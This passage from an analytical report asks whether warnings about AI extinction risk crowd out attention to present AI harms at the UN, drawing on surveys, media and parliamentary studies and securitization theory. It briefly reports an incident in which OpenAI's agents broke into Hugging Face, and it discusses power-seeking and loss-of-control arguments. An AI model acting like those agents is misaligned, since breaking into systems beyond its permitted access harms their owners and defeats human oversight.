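| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
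| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, the entries in the last four rows should be mostly negative, but only one is. That entry, −0.42, is the furthest from zero in the table and only just missed significance after the correction. The result did not recur in the third and largest study, so chance is a reasonable explanation, but the experiments do not rule out a small distracting effect. Across all groups in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

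The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about diplomats. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but diplomats have limited meeting time, and small delegations have few experts to send. An official may care as much about surveillance as before and still have no time left for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

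### What newspapers and parliaments talk about

The argument's second step, that extinction takes a large share of attention, is the easiest to check. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of them. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and the least in Africa.

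A language model did most of the sorting and made a fair number of mistakes, but probably not enough to turn 7 percent into a dominant share. Extinction could still have led the news for a few weeks without much effect on an average over nearly three years, and those may have been the weeks when ministers were deciding what to say in their speeches. Environmental risks appeared in under 2 percent of the articles, so if news coverage neglects a present harm, it is more likely to be environmental damage than jobs or disinformation.

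Parliaments have talked more about AI and work, an everyday concern, during years when extinction warnings were also prominent. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. AI came up in 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026, while the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the two shows that the share of all speeches dealing with AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent.

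The warnings may still have done harm, since debate about work might have grown faster without them. More talk about work did not mean more protection for workers. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were about enabling and investing in AI, 21.8 percent about regulating or restricting it, and 2.3 percent about compensating people who lose out. As in the Senate hearings, enthusiasm for AI competes with concern about its harms.

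Attention to AI at the UN has grown too. Natorski cites a count of about 39 speeches mentioning AI in the 2023 general debate, and the Assembly president counted 128 in 2026. The counts may use different methods, but the difference is large enough to suggest that speakers could discuss loss of control without spending less time on other AI harms. They may have spent less time on subjects unrelated to AI.

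### Has the UN securitized AI?

Extinction talk might also affect present harms by changing which institution handles AI. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, explains how an ordinary issue becomes a security issue. Someone with standing declares a threat to the survival of something people value. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, that audience allows measures that normal politics would not. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, stresses that a declaration without acceptance is only a "securitizing move". The theory is not a test of whether the threat is real.

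*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied securitization theory to 25 American texts. It distinguishes a logic of threat, which involves an enemy and an emergency, from a logic of risk, which calls for continuing precautions. A report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, followed the logic of threat and referred to China 696 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly followed the logic of risk. The paper classifies the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 as macrosecuritization, the term scholars use when the thing to protect is humanity as a whole.

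They also show where exceptional measures might begin. Requiring developers to report on large models is normal policy, like the rules for medicines and aircraft. Governments would probably have to treat AI as a security threat before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

UN debates meet only some of the theory's conditions:

- **Who declares the threat?** In September 2026 it was mainly Bengio and company heads, who had expertise but no vote. Guterres, who can bring threats to the Council himself, has more standing.
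- **What needs protection?** Bengio and Dario Amodei spoke of humanity, while many governments were more concerned about their own people or their independence.
- **Who must accept the claim?** A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto. At the September meeting the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A year earlier, the stated aims of the Council's open debate, in a United Nations transcript, had included considering its "potential role", so the organisers still regarded that role as an open question.
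- **What exceptional measure follows?** Licensing is ordinary for medicines, but it would be exceptional for the UN to impose it on AI companies. The Council has not done so.

Speakers at the UN have therefore made securitizing moves on AI, but the UN has not securitized it. Human security would not count as securitization either, because the General Assembly's 2012 resolution on it explicitly rules out coercive measures.

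Climate change offers a precedent for how states behave when an issue might move to the UN Security Council. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) summarises a study by Arias, who found that most UN discussion of climate did not treat it as a security threat. The Council's permanent members were more likely to treat it as one, because they gain control of an issue that moves there. Small island states may resist such a move because it gives the permanent members that control.

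AI fits this pattern only partly, since elected members have also convened Council meetings on it and the United States now opposes UN control. The precedent still suggests that a change of forum could sideline present harms, even without a shift in attention. If the main decisions on AI moved to the Council, most states would have no vote on them, and biased hiring software would have little chance of reaching the agenda. Shared alarm might not lead to common rules either, since *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China describe AI threats in similar terms but govern AI differently.

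### The reverse worry

People concerned about extreme risks fear the opposite, that present harms will draw attention from those risks. A broad agenda fills up with harms that have identifiable victims, established agencies and many votes behind them. Loss of control becomes one item among dozens, and every office can assume that another is dealing with it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects to critics who want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future.

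Some evidence from American states supports this worry. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research papers. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the reports and 46 percent of the relevant papers, but the committees gave significantly less emphasis to unlikely dangers with severe consequences than the papers did. The comparison uses the research literature as its standard, and researchers may give such dangers too much space.

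No UN office is responsible for loss of control of AI. The claim that the UN's broad AI agenda caused this is as unproven as the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. American opposition might have prevented such an office even if the UN had discussed only loss of control. The broad agenda may even have helped efforts to address the risk, because developing countries would probably have been less willing to create a Scientific Panel devoted only to frontier AI.

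Some philosophers would not regret the lack of such an office. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that governments' unprecedented concern about existential risk needs an equally strong argument to support it. The paper challenges the view that AI systems will tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. A month after it appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show that people would lose control permanently, but it makes worries about agents exceeding their limits harder to dismiss. Those worries alone could justify an office that collected incident reports.

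Present harms and extinction risk may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present AI harms can make existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe how this could happen if violations of rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies cooperate less, and countries then fail to respond to a catastrophe. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a sceptical essay, also suggests that work on present concerns can counter longer-term risks. These causal chains are plausible, but nobody has good estimates of their strength.

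In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby considers the UN one of the best places to deal with both kinds of risk. That may be right about what the UN should discuss, but an office with ten staff still has to decide how to divide their time between the two.

### How to test for displacement at the UN

None of these studies measures whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms inside the UN. Researchers could test this by comparing the years before and after a clear shift in language, such as the Council's first meeting on loss of control in September 2026. For each type of harm, they would need to measure its share of UN texts, the meeting time it gets, the posts assigned to it and the money spent on it.

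Existing studies offer methods for analyzing the texts. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes an MIT project in which researchers scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how thoroughly they covered each of 24 types of risk. Chueri and Törnberg had a language model classify speeches and checked its results against 538 speeches that a person had coded. The model and the person agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A study of UN debates should code the harm described rather than the vocabulary, and a second person should check a sample. It would also need rules for borderline cases, such as speeches about AI in nuclear command.

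Researchers should compare parts of the UN that hear a lot of extinction talk, such as the digital office, with parts that hear little, such as the Committee on the Rights of the Child. If extinction talk displaces work on present harms, that work would fall or grow more slowly mainly in the first group. A before-and-after comparison alone would not be enough, because the cash shortage could cut work on every harm at once, and the July break-in changed both what diplomats said and what they had reason to do. Any effect on staff posts and money would appear later than an effect on speeches, because the 2027 budget was already well advanced by September 2026.

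An invented example shows why the study needs amounts as well as shares. Suppose that a UN office's AI meetings and staff changed as follows:

| Subject | Meeting hours before | Meeting hours after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 60 | 120 | 6 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 90 | 1 | 3 |
| Development | 30 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 10 | 10 |

Present harms get more meeting time than before because total hours double, even though their share falls from 60 to 40 percent. Their share of posts also falls from 60 to 40 percent, but the number of posts stays at ten, so two people have stopped working on present harms. This displacement would not show up in a study of only speeches and meetings.

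Although this office doubled its hours on present harms from 60 to 120, talk of extinction may still have displaced some of that work. If comparable offices with little extinction talk raised their hours on present harms by half, the expected figure for this office would be 90, and its 120 would be no sign of displacement. If those offices tripled their hours, the expected figure would be 180, and this office would be 60 hours short.
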